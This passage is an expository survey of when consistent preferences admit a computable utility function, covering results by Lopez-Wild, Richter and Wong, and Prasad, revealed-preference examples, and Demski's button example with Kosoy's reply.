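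The theorem assumes that the outcomes form a computable Polish space. This is a set with a distance between any two members and a numbered list of simple points that come arbitrarily close to every member. An algorithm must be able to compute the distance between any two simple points. Every sequence whose terms get arbitrarily close to one another must also converge to a point in the space. The real numbers qualify, with fractions as the simple points, and so do the infinite sequences of 0s and 1s.

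The gambles over such outcomes form a computable Polish space too. A simple gamble has finitely many outcomes, all of them simple points, and its probabilities are fractions, so a program can list all the simple gambles and write each one down exactly. Lopez-Wild measures the distance between gambles with the Prokhorov metric, under which two gambles are close if we can turn one into the other by moving most of the probability a short way and the rest any distance. For example, a sure $10 is 0.01 away from both a sure $10.01 and a gamble that pays $10 with probability 0.99 and a million dollars otherwise.

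Lopez-Wild calls a ranking of gambles *computable continuous* if it meets two conditions:

1. For any gamble P, the gambles strictly above P form an open set, and so do those strictly below it. If Q is better than P, then so is every gamble close enough to Q.
2. For every simple gamble D, one algorithm lists small regions that together make up everything strictly below D, and another does the same for everything strictly above D.

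By the second condition, if a gamble is better or worse than D, an algorithm that receives increasingly accurate approximations to the gamble can eventually confirm which. As with lists and bundles, the algorithm need not confirm ties.

To build the utility function, we pick two simple gambles R ≺ S and give R utility 0 and S utility 1. For any fraction q, an algorithm can then list all the simple gambles D with utility below q. There are three cases.

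- If q is between 0 and 1, the gamble (1 − q)R + qS is simple and has utility q. The algorithm lists every D that it confirms is worse.
- If q is above 1, it mixes D with R. D has a utility below q exactly when (1/q)D + (1 − 1/q)R ≺ S.
- If q is below 0, it mixes D with S and compares the result with R, choosing the proportions so that a gamble with utility q would tie with R.

Reversing the comparisons gives a list of the simple gambles with a utility above q.

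For a gamble P that is not simple, the algorithm searches for a simple gamble D that is better than P and has a utility below q. Finding one proves that P's utility is below q. The search fails if P is the best gamble, because no D is better. Lopez-Wild treats values of q above the best gamble's utility or below the worst gamble's utility as separate cases, which an algorithm can't always recognise. Mixing P with R or S avoids the difficulty, because the algorithm then compares the mixture with a simple gamble and can confirm the result directly.

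By Lopez-Wild's Theorem 1, if a computable continuous ranking satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, a computable function v represents it and respects mixtures:

v(pP + (1 − p)Q) = p·v(P) + (1 − p)·v(Q).

Theorem 2 derives a utility function on outcomes from v, which is defined on gambles. Let u(x) be the value of v for the gamble that gives x for certain. Then u is computable, and the agent ranks gambles by their average u.

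If u is a computable utility function for such an agent, the computable utility functions are exactly those of the form au + b, where a and b are computable numbers and a > 0. Suppose u* is another computable utility function. Both functions give computable values to R and S, so we can compute a as the ratio (u*(S) − u*(R))/(u(S) − u(R)), and then b by subtraction. An agent who is indifferent between everything is a trivial exception, since a then makes no difference.

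### Using the preferences as an oracle

Lopez-Wild concludes more generally from the proof that an algorithm can compute a utility function if it can use the preference relation as an oracle. An oracle is a source of answers that an algorithm can consult even if no algorithm could produce them. The result therefore holds even when the agent's ranking is uncomputable, like that of the traveller whose utility for Bangkok is h.

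Many economists and philosophers treat utilities as an outsider's description of an agent, who need not calculate anything. The philosopher James Joyce, whom Lopez-Wild quotes, requires only that a third party who knew the agent's ranking could represent it by expected utility. Calibration is a method for doing this, though not necessarily a fast one. Lopez-Wild leaves the search for efficient algorithms to future work.

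With infinitely many outcomes, the oracle is enough to compute a utility function only if the preferences are continuous. Suppose the agent who cares only about having at least one litre of water ranks gambles by their probability of providing it. The agent satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and an oracle could correctly compare any two simple gambles. But if every measurement of a bottle's contents gives 1 litre, with an error that shrinks but never reaches zero, no number of answers about simple gambles will determine whether the bottle's utility is 0 or 1.

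### Bounded utilities and the converse

Continuity also forces the utility function to be bounded. Suppose an agent's utility for money is the number of dollars, and consider a 1/n chance of winning n dollars. The average payoff is one dollar for every n, so the agent prefers each of these gambles to a sure 50 cents. But as n grows, the gambles get arbitrarily close to getting nothing for certain, which is worse than 50 cents, so the ranking is not continuous. An algorithm also could not confirm from approximations that getting nothing for certain is worse than 50 cents, because after any finite number of approximations there might still be a tiny chance of an enormous prize. Agents with unbounded utilities need a different treatment of gambles.

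Shrinking the scale for an agent who may be indifferent between everything also becomes harder, because it requires an upper limit on the size of the utilities. Theorem 1 implies that this limit exists but gives no way to compute it. Lopez-Wild's construction simply starts from a pair R ≺ S. A search will find such a pair if one exists, but no search can establish that none exists.

In Theorem 3, Lopez-Wild proves that every agent who maximises the average of a computable utility function u has a computable continuous ranking if the outcomes form a computably compact space. In such a space, an algorithm can take any sequence of suitably listed open sets that covers the whole space and find finitely many of them that already cover it. The amounts from $0 to $1,000 form such a space, but the amounts with no upper limit do not. Compactness allows an algorithm to compute the largest and smallest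 values of u, and hence a bound on its size. By a result of Mathieu Hoyrup and Cristóbal Rojas, the average of u is then computable for every gamble. Since strict inequality between computable numbers is semi-decidable, an algorithm can confirm the agent's strict preferences.

Lopez-Wild leaves open whether the theorem holds without compactness, and no later paper on Lopez-Wild's list of papers settles it. But the proof needs very little change, because Hoyrup and Rojas's result requires a computable bound, not a compact space. Every bounded function has a whole-number bound, which is computable. So for any bounded computable u on a computable Polish space, ranking gambles by average utility gives a computable continuous ranking. Unbounded functions are not counterexamples, because they give some gambles no finite average and so fail to rank all gambles. Together with Theorem 2, this shows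 that an agent has a computable continuous ranking that satisfies the axioms exactly when it maximises the average of a bounded computable utility function.

Compactness still gives a stronger result, because it lets one algorithm find the bound for every u. The argument without compactness only shows that each u has a bound.

### When nobody knows the probabilities

Gambles have known probabilities, unlike elections and stock markets. Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem derives both probabilities and utilities from preferences between acts whose results depend on uncertain events. For example, an agent that would rather bet on rain than on a late train, for the same prize, considers rain more likely. The problem is then to turn such comparisons into numerical probabilities.

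Lopez-Wild's *Computable Qualitative Probability* gives conditions under which an algorithm can do this. The agent's comparisons must be complete and transitive, and they must add up as probabilities do. For example, if A is less likely than B and C is less likely than D, then "A or C" must be less likely than "B or D" when B and D can't both happen. The agent starts with a list of simple events that a program can combine with "and", "or" and "not". For each simple event, an algorithm must be able to list the simple events that are strictly less likely and those strictly more likely. Lopez-Wild also assumes a form of continuity for growing sequences of events, and that every event with nonzero probability can be divided into less likely ones.

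Divisibility makes the probabilities unique. If the only uncertainty is one toss of a bent coin, "heads is more likely than tails" fits any probability of heads strictly between 1/2 and 1. But if the agent also compares heads with events of every intermediate likelihood, only one number fits. The theorem is that under these conditions an algorithm can compute the probability of every simple event from the comparisons.

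The construction divides all possibilities into two equally likely halves, then halves those, and so on, much as one marks a ruler. Since the algorithm can't confirm that two halves are equally likely, it builds them gradually. It first assigns most of the possibilities to one half or the other and keeps a remainder. In each round, it leaves at most half of the remainder for the next and distributes the rest so that the halves differ in likelihood by no more than what is left. In the limit, the halves are equally likely.

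Some steps of the proof divide cases according to whether two events tie, which no algorithm can always determine. The algorithm can avoid this by using nearly equal pieces. It searches for a division of all possibilities into N simple events such that any k of them are together less likely than any k + 1, for every k below N. Such divisions exist, and the algorithm can confirm one because every comparison is strict. Any k of the pieces then have a total probability between (k − 1)/N and (k + 1)/N. To measure the probability of rain, the algorithm compares rain with the first piece, the first two, the first three and so on. At most one of these comparisons is a tie, so the algorithm can stop once all but one have finished. This gives the probability to within 2/N.

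A computable version of Savage's theorem would have to combine this with calibration. An algorithm would first recover probabilities from bets, then use events with known probabilities to make gambles. Lopez-Wild hopes for a single natural condition on preferences between acts that would make both the probabilities and the utilities computable, but leaves finding one to future work.

Savage's axioms also allow a fair lottery with one ticket for every natural number. If each ticket had the same positive chance of winning, the total would be infinite, so each must have probability 0, even though some ticket is certain to win. Such a lottery can satisfy finite additivity, which requires the probabilities of finitely many exclusive events to add up to the probability that one of them happens, but it violates countable additivity, which requires the same of an infinite sequence of exclusive events.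 The statistician Bruno de Finetti thought that rational people should be free to believe in such a lottery.

Lopez-Wild (2026), in *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*, argues that no algorithm could hold that belief, because merely finitely additive probabilities are uncomputable. Suppose a machine is told, one number at a time, whether each ticket is in a set, and must estimate the probability that the winner is in the set with an error of less than 1/2. It has to answer after seeing finitely many numbers. If all of them were in the set, the set might contain every natural number, with probability 1, or no others, with probability 0. No estimate is within less than 1/2 of both. Lopez-Wild concludes that coherent agents with limited computing power must have countably additive beliefs, and that no norm of rationality can require anything else of them.

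That conclusion is too strong, because it depends on how events are described to the agent. Lopez-Wild states the theorem for any collection of events that a countable list generates, and describes events by approximations. But suppose the agent considers only finite sets of tickets and sets that leave out finitely many, and receives a finite description of each, such as "all except 3 and 7". A simple program can then assign probability 0 to the finite sets and 1 to the others. These probabilities are computable and finitely additive, but not countably additive. The argument does apply to an agent who must assess arbitrary infinite sets from partial information.

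In *Bayesian Convergence for Computably Bounded Agents* (2025), Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando also defend computable probabilities as a model of more realistic reasoners. But an agent with computable probabilities may still be unable to learn by the usual rule of conditioning on evidence. Lopez-Wild cites a 2019 result of Ackerman, Freer and Roy that conditional probabilities are sometimes uncomputable.

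### Constructive and computer-checked proofs

Another approach is to prove the expected utility theorem using only constructive logic, so that the proof provides a method for computing the utility function. Prasad (2023) tries this in *Expected Utility from a Constructive Viewpoint* and finds that the classical theorem fails with constructive logic alone.

In Prasad's framework, gambles and preferences can depend on a quantity that the agent observes only approximately. Suppose one option pays x dollars and another pays one dollar, and the agent can only measure x to within an interval. If x is exactly 1, every interval contains values that favour the first option and values that favour the second, so the agent can establish neither a preference nor indifference. Prasad treats this inability to compare as a separate case. Better measurements may turn it into a preference, but they never overturn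 a preference already established.

Prasad constructs preferences that satisfy the usual axioms, suitably restated, but have no continuous expected utility function. The problem arises where the agent can't compare any two gambles. In classical logic, such an agent counts as indifferent between all gambles, so every outcome gets the same utility, but this step isn't valid in constructive logic. Prasad therefore assumes minimal comparability, which means that the agent either ranks some two gambles unequally or is indifferent between all gambles. If this holds around every point, utility functions exist locally, though they may not combine into one. A slightly stronger version gives a single utility function for the whole space.

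This yields an algorithm in principle, because a constructive proof shows how to produce what it proves to exist. But the algorithm needs evidence for each assumption, including evidence of which half of minimal comparability holds, and a calibration algorithm lacks that information while it searches for R ≺ S. When there are finitely many outcomes and a program confirms preferences step by step, shrinking the scale makes the information unnecessary. Prasad's theory also covers measurement and observation in general, where there may be no sequence of steps to count.

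Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, used the proof assistant Lean 4 to check the classical theorem for finitely many outcomes. The proof calibrates every outcome against the best and the worst. Li also proved that the utility function is unique up to positive linear rescaling.

Li writes that the formalisation allows users to extract verified algorithms, but the published code does not include one that computes utilities. The function that should construct a utility function from preferences is a placeholder that returns 0 for every outcome. The definition of expected utility is marked "noncomputable", so Lean does not compile it into a program. To decide whether two real numbers are equal, Li relies on a classical principle that asserts an answer without giving a procedure for finding it. *A Kernel-Clean Lean Mechanization of Classical Lottery in Action* (2026) has a similar gap for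 a related theorem about average utility. Its Lean code proves that a utility representation implies the axioms, but leaves the harder direction, from the axioms to a utility function, as a named step without a proof in that file.

Li's example of finding utilities from preferences over four technology stocks uses an oracle that takes any two gambles and returns whether the first is at least as good as the second. This oracle too is a placeholder, and it always answers yes. No program for a real investor's preferences could replace it if the probabilities can be any real numbers. Computable functions are continuous, so a program that answers yes or no for every pair of gambles can't change its answer as the probabilities vary, and must give the same answer for every pair. Since every gamble is at least as good as itself, that answer is yes, which means the investor is indifferent between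 all gambles. Calibration by thirds avoids this problem because it only needs a program that confirms strict preferences and may run forever on ties.

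## Which consistent preferences have no computable utility function?

Consistent preferences can lack a computable utility function when they depend on facts that no algorithm can confirm, such as whether a program runs forever. They can also lack one when the agent leaves some options unranked, even if an algorithm can confirm every preference the agent has. Even a shopper who never contradicts herself and follows a rule that a pocket calculator could apply can have no computable utility function.

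### Preferring programs that halt

Suppose an agent ranks computer programs that take no input. It prefers every program that halts to every program that runs forever, and is otherwise indifferent. This ranking is complete and transitive. One utility function that represents it assigns 1 to programs that halt and 0 to the rest.

No utility function for this ranking is computable. Suppose some utility function u were computable. Let a be a program that loops forever and b one that stops at once, and choose a rational number q between u(a) and u(b). Every program ties with either a or b, so its utility is u(a) or u(b), never q. We could then decide whether any program p halts by computing u(p) more and more accurately until we knew which side of q it was on, but no algorithm can solve the halting problem.

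The assumption that strict preference is semi-decidable fails here because no algorithm can confirm every case in which p runs forever and is therefore worse than b. The same problem arose with the tickets that led to either Cardiff or Amsterdam.

The argument works only if there are infinitely many programs. For any thousand programs, a computer could store a table of 0s and 1s that gives the right utilities, so a computable utility function exists even if we don't know which table is right.

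An impatient agent, which also prefers programs that halt sooner to programs that halt later, has a computable utility function even for the full list. Let u(p) be 2⁻ᵏ if p halts at step k and 0 if p never halts, which we have already seen is computable. This agent shares all the first agent's strict preferences and adds more. So the difficulty for the first agent comes from its indifference to when a program halts. It must assign exactly the same number to a program that halts at once and one that halts after a trillion steps, and a different number to programs that never halt.

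### Continuous preferences over bundles

Debreu's theorem guarantees a continuous utility function for any complete, transitive and continuous ranking of bundles, but not a computable one. Suppose rice is the only good, and an agent's utility for n kilos is 1 if the nth program halts and 0 if it does not, with straight lines joining these values. The agent's preferences are continuous, but any computable utility function for them would decide which programs halt, by the argument above.

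Bridges and Richman published a "recursive counterexample" to Debreu's theorem ("recursive" is an older word for "computable"), which Richter and Wong cite in *Computable preference and utility*. The counterexample seems to conflict with the theorem that every computable preference over bundles has a computable utility function. The two results can both be right only if they make different assumptions.

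Richter and Wong's theorem applies to the set of all bundles of computable quantities. It assumes that strict preference is semi-decidable and cotransitive, and never holds in both directions. A counterexample to a computable version of Debreu's theorem must therefore use a different set of options, require more of the utility function, or drop one of these assumptions, as the rice example does with semi-decidability.

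There would still be no counterexample if we required one general method that turns every program for confirming preferences into a program for computing utilities. Richter and Wong's proof does not give such a method, but their utilities all lie between 0 and 1, so we can get one by shrinking the scale as we did for gambles.

### Preferences with gaps

An agent might have no view on how some options compare. No utility function can represent this exactly, since any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. We can still look for a function that respects the preferences the agent does have, meaning that u(x) < u(y) whenever x ≺ y. The impatient agent's utility function does this for the agent who only cares about halting, because it preserves all of that agent's strict preferences and only breaks ties.

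Some incomplete, semi-decidable preferences have no computable utility function that respects them. We can build an example from a list of all programs. The nth program might compute a utility function, loop forever or print nonsense, and no algorithm can always tell which. So we keep every program and reserve three options for the nth one, aₙ, bₙ and xₙ. At first the agent prefers bₙ to aₙ and has no view on xₙ.

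We then run the nth program to get better and better approximations to the utilities of its three options, and respond to whichever of these happens first:

- If the approximations establish that xₙ has a higher utility than aₙ, we declare xₙ worse than aₙ, and therefore also worse than bₙ.
- If they establish that xₙ has a lower utility than bₙ, we declare xₙ better than bₙ, and therefore also better than aₙ.

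Suppose the nth program computes a function u that respects the agent's preferences. Then u(aₙ) < u(bₙ), so u(xₙ) must be above u(aₙ) or below u(bₙ), and close enough approximations will eventually show at least one of these. For example, if aₙ, bₙ and xₙ have utilities 0, 1 and 0.6, approximations to within 0.1 are enough to show that u(xₙ) > u(aₙ). If we first find that u(xₙ) > u(aₙ), we declare xₙ worse than aₙ. If we first find that u(xₙ) < u(bₙ), we declare xₙ better than bₙ. Either way, u contradicts the agent's preferences, so no computable function respects them.

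A program can't avoid this by waiting for our declaration before it gives a number for xₙ, because we make no declaration until the program has given us good enough approximations. Both would wait forever, and the program would never compute a utility for xₙ.

The resulting preferences are consistent. The agent never compares options from different trios, and within a trio xₙ ends up below both of the others, above both of them, or unranked, so there are no cycles. The preferences are also semi-decidable, because we can confirm any of them by carrying out the construction until the declaration appears. A utility function that respects them exists, but it isn't computable. It assigns 1 to every aₙ and 2 to every bₙ, then assigns 3 to xₙ if we ever declare xₙ better than bₙ and 0 otherwise.

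The only missing assumption is completeness. Without it, the method of sorting options into a lower and an upper set would get stuck on any xₙ that stays unranked.

### Filling the gaps

One response is to complete the preferences by adding comparisons until the agent ranks every pair, while keeping all its original strict preferences. For the trios, no completion has a semi-decidable strict preference. If one did, the theorem for complete rankings of a numbered list would give it a computable utility function. That function would also respect the original preferences, and we have just seen that no computable function does.

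Logicians have studied closely related questions about partial orders, which are rankings that may leave some pairs uncompared but allow no ties. *Computably enumerable partial orders* (Cholak, Dzhafarov and colleagues, 2011) examines orders whose relations "may only be revealed over time" and credits John Case with earlier work on extending them. Case proved in 1976 that some semi-decidable partial orders have no semi-decidable completion without ties, and Roy later proved this independently.

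Case's theorem does not by itself rule out a computable utility function, because utility functions allow ties. Suppose that for each n there are two contracts, each of which pays one dollar unless we reduce it. We run the nth program to get its answer to which of the two should rank lower in a completion without ties. If it outputs an answer at step k, we cut the payment on the other contract by 2⁻ᵏ dollars, so the program has ranked the better contract below the worse one. No program can therefore break all the ties without contradicting a preference for more money. Since a semi-decidable ranking without ties is decidable, no semi-decidable completion without ties exists. The payments are still a computable utility function, like those on the earlier contracts, whereas the trios exclude even completions with ties.

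If an algorithm can instead confirm every case in which x ⪯ y fails, a computable utility function exists, whether or not there are gaps. Cholak and colleagues prove that we can then match each option with a set of whole numbers so that x ⪯ y holds exactly when every number in x's set is also in y's. A program can decide whether any given number is in any given option's set. Whenever the algorithm confirms that x ⪯ y fails, the construction adds an unused number to the set of every option that might still rank at least as high as x, which includes x but not y.

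A computable utility function therefore exists. One such function gives each option the sum of 2⁻ⁿ⁻¹ over the numbers n in its set, counting from 0. The first k terms determine the utility to within 2⁻ᵏ. Tied options have the same set and so the same utility. A better option's set contains everything in the worse option's set and at least one more number, so its utility is higher.

For complete preferences this adds nothing, because x ⪯ y fails exactly when y ≺ x, so confirming a failure is the same as confirming a strict preference. When preferences are incomplete, x ⪯ y can also fail because the agent does not rank x and y. In the trios, confirming such a failure would mean confirming that we will never make a declaration about xₙ, which no algorithm can always do.

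Decidable preferences meet the condition, since an algorithm that can always tell whether x ⪯ y holds can confirm every case where it fails. They also have decidable completions, which are easier to construct. In *Computability-Theoretic and Proof-Theoretic Aspects of Partial and Linear Orderings*, Downey, Hirschfeldt and colleagues describe a version of insertion for preferences with no ties. It goes through the list and puts each new option immediately below the lowest earlier option that the agent prefers to it. If there is no such option, the new one goes on top.

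Suppose another traveller prefers Cardiff to Amsterdam and Bangkok to Delhi, but can't compare Cardiff or Amsterdam with Bangkok or Delhi. If the list is Amsterdam, Cardiff, Bangkok, Delhi, then Cardiff goes above Amsterdam, Bangkok goes on top, and Delhi goes just below Bangkok. The completion ranks Delhi above Cardiff, though the traveller has no preference between them. A different list might have put Cardiff above Delhi.

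A computable completion can also change the character of the preferences. Downey and colleagues recount a result of Rosenstein and Statman that a maze can illustrate. Logicians can construct an infinite maze whose paths split at most two ways at each junction and never rejoin. A program can map the maze, but none can trace an endless path through it. An agent prefers junctions further along the same path and doesn't compare junctions on different branches. No algorithm can then list an endless sequence of junctions, each better than the last, because the list would trace an endless path.

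Given any computable completion without ties, an algorithm can produce such a list. It starts with the entrance and repeatedly adds the lowest-ranked unlisted junction that lies one step beyond a listed one. Each new junction ranks above the previous one, because either it was already available at the previous step and the algorithm chose a lower-ranked one, or it lies one step beyond that previous junction. The completion therefore contains an endless series of improvements that an algorithm can follow, although the original preferences contained no such series.

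Downey and colleagues prove a similar result about density. They construct a decidable partial order that contains no dense chain, which is a chain with another of its options between any two. But every computable completion of this order without ties contains a dense chain that an algorithm can find.

### Purchases that follow a computable rule

So far we have taken the agent's preferences as given, but economists often infer them from purchases. A shopper who buys one bundle when she could have afforded a different one reveals that she prefers the first. The Strong Axiom of Revealed Preference, which the economist Hendrik Houthakker introduced, is the condition that these revealed preferences never form a cycle. For example, if she reveals a preference for x over y and for y over z, she must not reveal one for z over x.

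Suppose rice costs $1 a kilo and oil $2 a litre, and a shopper spends $10 on 2 kilos of rice and 4 litres of oil. The next week the prices are swapped, and she spends $10 on 4 kilos of rice and 2 litres of oil. Each time, she could have bought the other bundle for $8, so she has revealed a preference for each over the other. No utility function can make both purchases the unique best choice she could afford.

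With finitely many purchases, the Strong Axiom guarantees a computable utility function. Richter and Wong prove this for a shopper who always spends her whole income, when all prices, incomes and quantities are computable numbers. Their utility function is strictly increasing, so more of any good is always better. It is also strictly concave, meaning a weighted average of two different bundles has a higher utility than the same weighted average of their utilities. This makes each purchase the only best choice within its budget. The theorem is a computable version of Matzkin and Richter's 1991 theorem.

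A small example shows why finite data are easy to fit with a computable utility function. Suppose the shopper had bought 4 kilos and 3 litres at the first prices, and 3 kilos and 4 litres at the second. Each bundle costs $10 when she buys it and $11 in the other week, so she reveals no preference between them. Let the utility of r kilos and o litres be the smaller of r + 2o and 2r + o. In the first week, r + 2o is a bundle's cost in dollars, so no bundle she can afford has a utility above 10, and the one she buys has a utility of exactly 10. The same argument works for the second week, when the cost is 2r + o. This utility function leaves some ties, since 6 kilos and 2 litres would also give 10 in the first week, but adding a slight curve to each formula removes them. Longer records need more formulas and suitable constants, but only finitely many.

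The Strong Axiom does not guarantee a computable utility function when the purchases cover infinitely many budgets. A demand function gives the bundle that a shopper buys at each combination of prices and income. Richter and Wong cite an example from Hurwicz and Richter's *Revealed preference without demand continuity assumptions* (1971). The demand function is computable and satisfies the Strong Axiom, and the shopper always spends the whole income. But the purchases reveal that the shopper prefers one unit of the first good alone, (1, 0), to some bundle y, and prefers y to every bundle in a sequence that gets arbitrarily close to (1, 0). Any utility function for this shopper must therefore jump at (1, 0), so it cannot be computable.

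The same thing happens with a shopper whose first few purchases are as follows.

| Price of rice per kilo | Price of oil per litre | Income | Rice bought (kilos) | Oil bought (litres) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $1 | $2 | 1 | 0 |
| $2.50 | $1 | $2.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| $1.75 | $1 | $1.6875 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| $1.375 | $1 | $1.359375 | 0.875 | 0.15625 |

In the rows after the first, t is 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8 and so on. Rice costs 1 + 3t dollars, and the shopper buys 1 − t kilos of rice and t + 2t² litres of oil.

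When she bought the kilo of rice, she could have bought half a kilo and a litre of oil for the same $2, so she prefers the kilo of rice. When she bought the half kilo and the litre, she could have bought the bundle in the third row for exactly her income of $2.25. When she bought that bundle, she could have afforded the one in the fourth row, and so on without end. She never buys a bundle when she could have afforded one from an earlier row, so no cycle arises.

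Any utility function u for her must therefore give the kilo of rice a higher number than the second bundle, the second a higher number than the third, and so on. But the bundles get closer and closer to a kilo of rice with no oil, so if u were continuous, their utilities would approach the utility of the kilo of rice. Instead, they start below it and keep falling. So u is not continuous, and no algorithm can compute it.

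These purchases follow a simple rule at all prices and incomes. Let p be the price of a kilo of rice, q the price of a litre of oil and w the shopper's income. If she can afford a kilo of rice, she buys it and splits any remaining money equally between the two goods. If she can't, she buys 1 − √((p − w)/q) kilos of rice, or as close to that as her budget allows, and spends the rest on oil. When w = p, both parts of the rule give one kilo of rice and no oil, so the rule is computable even though no algorithm can always tell which part applies.

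She also satisfies the Strong Axiom at every budget, because she ranks all bundles in one complete and transitive order and always buys the single best bundle she can afford. She prefers any bundle with at least a kilo of rice to any bundle with less. If two bundles both contain less than a kilo, she prefers the one with the higher value of o/t − t, where o is the litres of oil and t is how many kilos the rice falls short of one kilo. If both contain at least a kilo, she prefers the one with the higher product of oil and rice beyond the first kilo.

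The shopper's ranking has utility functions, but its strict preference is not semi-decidable. The shopper prefers exactly one kilo of rice to half a kilo with a litre of oil, but prefers the rice and oil to some bundles arbitrarily close to the one kilo. So no algorithm that uses increasingly precise measurements of the bundles could confirm the first preference, and Richter and Wong's codes don't help.

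Richter and Wong show that computable utility functions often give computable choices. They assume the utility function is quasi-concave, which means that a mixture of two bundles is never worse than both of them. If such a function is computable and there is always a unique best affordable bundle, an algorithm can find that bundle from the prices and income. The converse fails, because an algorithm can compute all the shopper's choices even though she has no computable utility function.

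Nobody could discover this from her receipts alone. Any list of her recorded purchases is finite and satisfies the Strong Axiom, so by Richter and Wong's theorem some computable utility function accounts for every purchase on it.

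## Can an agent value the infinite future without a computable utility over worlds?

An agent can care whether something ever happens in an endless future, even though no computable function of whole histories can represent that preference. The agent can still compute how good its prospects are if it can compute the probability that the thing will ever happen.

### A button with no deadline

Abram Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, describes an agent whose task is to press a button. It gets 10 units of utility if it ever presses the button and loses 10 if it never does. The day it presses doesn't matter, so each day the agent is willing to wait until the next.

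Demski uses the example against a view that the essay calls reductive utility. On this view, a world is a complete physical description of the universe, a rational agent's preferences are a function from worlds to real numbers, and that function is computable. The usual reason for requiring computability is that an agent has to use its utility function in its calculations, which seems impossible if it can't evaluate the function. Demski doesn't recall anyone defending the whole view in print, but suspects that many people assume a good part of it.

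We can write a history as an infinite sequence, with a 1 for each day the agent presses and a 0 for every other day. The utility depends only on whether the sequence contains a 1, and we saw earlier that no algorithm can compute this from the sequence. The utility is discontinuous at the all-zero history, because histories that match it for arbitrarily many days before the first press still differ from it in utility by 20.

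Demski notes that adding the agent's source code to the description doesn't help in general. The agent might run another program and wait for it to halt before pressing the button, so an algorithm that could always compute the utility from the code would solve the halting problem.

We could change the notation for histories so that the first symbol determines the utility, by putting an extra 1 at the front of every history in which the agent eventually presses and an extra 0 at the front of the all-zero history. But a 1 followed by zeros forever would then describe no history, and nobody could discover this by reading a finite part of the sequence. Demski pointed out this flaw to a reader of the essay and challenged the reader to find a notation without it.

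No way of describing histories by infinite sequences of 0s and 1s makes the utility computable if every sequence describes some history and an algorithm can read off from a description what happened on any given day. For each n, take a description of a history in which the agent first presses on day n. Infinitely many of these descriptions have the same first symbol, infinitely many of those have the same second symbol, and so on. These shared symbols form a sequence d. Every finite beginning of d is also the beginning of descriptions with arbitrarily late first presses, so d must describe the history with no press. An algorithm for the utility would output roughly −10 after reading some finite beginning of d, so it would wrongly output the same value for some descriptions in which the agent presses.

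### Values for events

Demski's alternative starts from a theory by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, for which the mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied the axioms in the 1960s. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, introduces it to economists. The agent ranks events, which are propositions such as "I have a refreshing swim with friends". It can combine them with "and", "or" and "not". Each event A has a probability P(A) and a value V(A), and if A and B can't both be true, then

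V(A or B) = [P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

The value of "A or B" is therefore the average of the values of A and B, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a swim without cramp has probability 0.19 and value 10, and a swim with cramp has probability 0.01 and value −40. Then swimming has value (1.9 − 0.4)/0.2 = 7.5.

A swim with cramp is not a final outcome either, because the swimmer may or may not drown. Bolker assumes that every event divides further in this way, so no event specifies a whole world. Savage gave the refreshing swim as an example of a consequence, which in his theory has its own utility. Broome objects that people's preferences about anything depend on what they think it might lead to.

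The agent's ranking of events must be complete, transitive and continuous in a sense explained below. It must also satisfy two further axioms.

1. Averaging: if A and B exclude each other and A is better than B, then "A or B" ranks strictly between them. If A and B tie, "A or B" ties with both.
2. Impartiality: suppose A and B tie and exclude each other. To test whether they are equally likely, join each to a third event C that excludes both and is better or worse than they are, and see whether "A or C" ties with "B or C". If they tie for one such C, they must tie for every other.

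Bolker proved that an agent who satisfies these axioms ranks events by some V that obeys the averaging formula. Broome concedes that impartiality is hard to motivate without already assuming the theory, but finds the same fault in one of Savage's axioms. The theory doesn't need von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom because it never mixes outcomes in arbitrary proportions, so an agent doesn't have to imagine, for example, a coin toss that determines tomorrow's weather.

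Now suppose the agent with the button gives probability 1/2 to never pressing and 1/2^(t+1) to first pressing on day t. The chances for day 1, day 2, day 3 and so on are 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, …, which add up to the other 1/2. After three days without a press, two possibilities remain. The agent presses later, which had probability 1/32 + 1/64 + … = 1/16, or it never presses, which had probability 1/2. The chance that it will ever press is now

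(1/16) / (1/16 + 1/2) = 1/9,

and the value of its situation is 10 × 1/9 − 10 × 8/9, or about −7.8. After n days the chance is 1/(2ⁿ + 1).

| Days without pressing | Chance of ever pressing | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | −3.3 |
| 2 | 1/5 | −6 |
| 3 | 1/9 | −7.8 |
| 10 | 1/1,025 | −9.98 |

These calculations use only the values of two events, "I press at some point" and "I never press", and probabilities that a calculator can compute, so none of them requires evaluating a whole world. An agent choosing by these values would press on the first day, since pressing is worth 10 and waiting is worth −3.3.

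(The figure for waiting is the value of learning that the agent has waited, which many philosophers think is the wrong guide to action. Broome gives the example of two selfish twins who think alike. Each does better by acting nastily whatever the other does, but the theory favours acting nicely, because it is a sign that the other twin will act nicely too. Broome concludes that the theory is better suited to judging how good things are than to deciding what to do. With this button the difference doesn't matter, since pressing today guarantees the maximum.)

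### When a random program controls the button

Vanessa Kosoy replied in a review of Demski's essay that won a prize in the forum LessWrong's *2020 Review*. Kosoy accepts that the expectation is easy to compute in Demski's example, but asks how often this happens when the utility function is uncomputable. In Kosoy's counterexample, the utilities stay the same and a randomly chosen program decides when to press the button.

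A computer can choose the program by tossing a fair coin each time it needs to read another symbol. It runs one step of the program a day and presses the button on the day the program halts, if it ever does. In t steps the computer reads at most t symbols, so we can calculate the exact probability of a press on any given day t by trying all 2ᵗ sequences of tosses and finding the fraction for which the program halts at step t.

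The probability that the computer ever presses is Chaitin's halting probability, usually written Ω. No algorithm can compute Ω, because we could use one to solve the halting problem. To find out whether a given program of n symbols halts, we would run all programs side by side until those that had halted had a total probability less than 2⁻ⁿ below Ω. If the given program was still running at that point, it would never halt, because the tosses produce it with probability 2⁻ⁿ and its halting would push the total above Ω.

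At the start, the expected utility is 10Ω − 10(1 − Ω) = 20Ω − 10, so it is uncomputable too. It remains uncomputable after any number of days without a press. If s is the probability of a press in the first n days, then after n days without one the chance of ever seeing a press is (Ω − s)/(1 − s). Since s is a known fraction, anyone who could compute this chance could work out Ω.

This can affect what the agent does. Suppose it can give up c units of utility to guarantee that someone will press. It should do so if c is less than 20(1 − Ω). An algorithm can confirm that c is too large by finding enough programs that halt, but it can't confirm every c that is small enough. If it could, it could bound Ω from both sides and compute it to any precision, which is impossible.

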